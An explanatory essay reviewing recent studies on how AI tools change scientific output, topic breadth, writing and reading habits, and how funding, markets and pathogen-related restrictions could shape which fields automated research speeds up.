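Scientists have used AI for decades, so researchers can check whether it has already changed what scientists study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify which papers had used AI from their titles and abstracts. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, and its labels closely matched experts' labels on a sample.

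Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers measured this by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The range was narrower in all six sciences, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

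Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists gather around popular results without building on each other's work. They also found that the availability of data seemed to matter a lot to how fast AI spread in a topic, while the topic's earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. We would expect this if AI draws research towards problems with plenty of data.

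None of this proves that AI caused the differences. Ambitious, well-funded scientists may be the first to try new tools, and they would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which weakens this explanation but, as they acknowledge, doesn't rule it out.

The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show whether AI has narrowed science as a whole. If every AI paper were an addition to the work people would have done anyway, science would cover at least as many topics as before. It gets narrower only if people give up other topics to write AI papers. AI was used in fewer than one paper in 100 over the whole period, so this can't yet have had much effect on the total. Most of the AI papers also used older methods for finding patterns in data, so they are weak evidence about agents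 that can plan an experiment.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar concentration in a larger collection, covering 227 million works up to 2024. It separated papers that used AI as a method from papers that only discussed it. The papers that used AI clustered in a few topics close to computer science and often relied on familiar statistical methods. They were also cited more often and, outside some physical sciences and engineering, retracted more often. The additional retractions might reflect worse work or closer checking.

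Language models also affect research because scientists write with them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, compared its word choices with those in the originals, and used the differences to detect AI-assisted writing in later papers. They counted an author as a user of language models from the first paper their detector flagged, and compared the author's output before and after that paper with the output of similar non-users.

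After adoption, authors' output rose by 36% in an archive mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in one for biology and 60% in one for the social sciences and law. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89%. Much of the benefit was probably help with writing in English, which is valuable and fair but doesn't mean these researchers were making discoveries up to 89% faster.

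The study also found that good writing had become a worse guide to good research. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to pass peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Reviewers are therefore losing a quick way to judge papers just as they have more to read, a problem that mathematicians already have with OpenAI's manuscripts.

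But language models seem to have widened what scientists read. Scientists who used them cited books 12% more often, along with slightly newer and less famous papers. The best evidence comes from February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. People arriving from Bing then opened books 26% more often compared with those arriving from Google. Microsoft chose the date, so individual readers' habits are less likely to explain the increase. This is consistent with Hao and colleagues' results, since a scientist can read more widely while working on the same few problems as everyone else.

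Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't shown that language models caused the rise in output. One problem is how they date adoption. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts written without AI, an author who posts two papers in a quiet year has about a 10% chance of being mistaken for an AI user, while one who posts ten in a busy year has about a 40% chance. A busy year could therefore make an author look like a new user, and the extra papers would then look like a result of using AI. The team still found a rise when they tried other detection methods and thresholds, but its size varied.

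Even if AI did cause the whole rise, more papers may not mean more progress. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. They think the growth in papers may be part of the reason, because scientists who can't keep up with their reading fall back on work that is already famous and miss unusual ideas. If so, speeding up publication would not remove the bottleneck, which is how much scientists can read.

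They also worry about predictions that work without anyone understanding why. Astronomers who believed that the sun went round the earth could predict the planets' movements very well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. They would never have discovered their mistake through better predictions alone. AI could improve predictions in a similar way in many fields, and so lead scientists to keep using bad theories. Errors are a more immediate problem. Machine learning had already led to mistakes in over 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI became common.

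The weak point in their argument is how progress is measured, as they partly concede. One well-known measure is based on whether later papers stop citing a paper's predecessors, as they should if the paper has made those predecessors obsolete. By that measure, AlphaFold wasn't disruptive. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that novelty and breakthroughs have not risen along with output, but the studies it cites as evidence date from 2011 to 2023, too early to show much about language models.

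A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it describes the AI of July 2025, whereas the people who predict a century of progress in a decade have much more capable systems in mind. That is a fair complaint, and the effect on novelty might even reverse. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things that scientists already know. Weak or moderate AI makes familiar ground cheaper to work on, so scientists stay there. Only when AI becomes capable enough do they venture further out. On this view, the narrowing of the past few decades is a poor guide to what automated researchers would do. (Oddly, the same models imply that very capable AI could slow economic growth, because scientists would spread out and leave knowledge thinner.)

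### Who decides what the machines work on

Automated researchers could work on almost anything, so the pattern of progress also depends on who controls the chips they run on. At first this would mostly be the companies that built them. Those companies would have good reason to use them to improve AI, and then to work on whatever customers will pay for, such as software, financial analysis and drugs. Most of that would widen the lead of fields that are already fast. Drug development is slower, but a company that wanted to speed it up would soon have to spend its money on laboratories and trials instead of on running more automated researchers. Companies would have little reason to work on problems with few or no paying customers, such as ecology or vaccines against germs that don't exist yet.

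Laboratory time also has to be allocated. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a market where human scientists and AI agents trade data, services and access to scarce equipment. If the highest bidder always won, research on baldness might get laboratory robots before research on malaria. They therefore argue that someone has to design the market to serve the public good.

Public programmes can pay for what the market neglects. President Trump launched the largest American one, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and AI models in a shared platform, and to use it on national priorities such as energy and advanced materials. A programme like this could help slower sciences catch up if it paid for new measurements and automated laboratories. If it mostly bought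 computing power, it would favour the fields that were already ahead. For science generally, Hao and colleagues similarly recommend AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data, because analysing existing data more thoroughly keeps everyone working in the same areas.

Restrictions can change which fields speed up most by slowing one kind of work. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests about dangerous pathogens, and run separate filters to catch what the models miss. This is a form of differential technological development, since it slows some work on pathogens without slowing mathematics or materials science. But people who develop vaccines ask many of the same questions as people who want to cause harm, and a crude filter would slow both groups. A company could reduce this problem by giving fuller access to laboratories after checking their staff and purpose.

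Refusals also protect people only as long as every developer of a comparable model uses them, and anyone with enough skill can remove them from a model that is free to download. Companies that make DNA to order can add another check by screening orders. An attacker has to obtain physical material whichever model produced the design, so screening can work against designs from any model, provided that the attacker can't find a supplier who doesn't screen.
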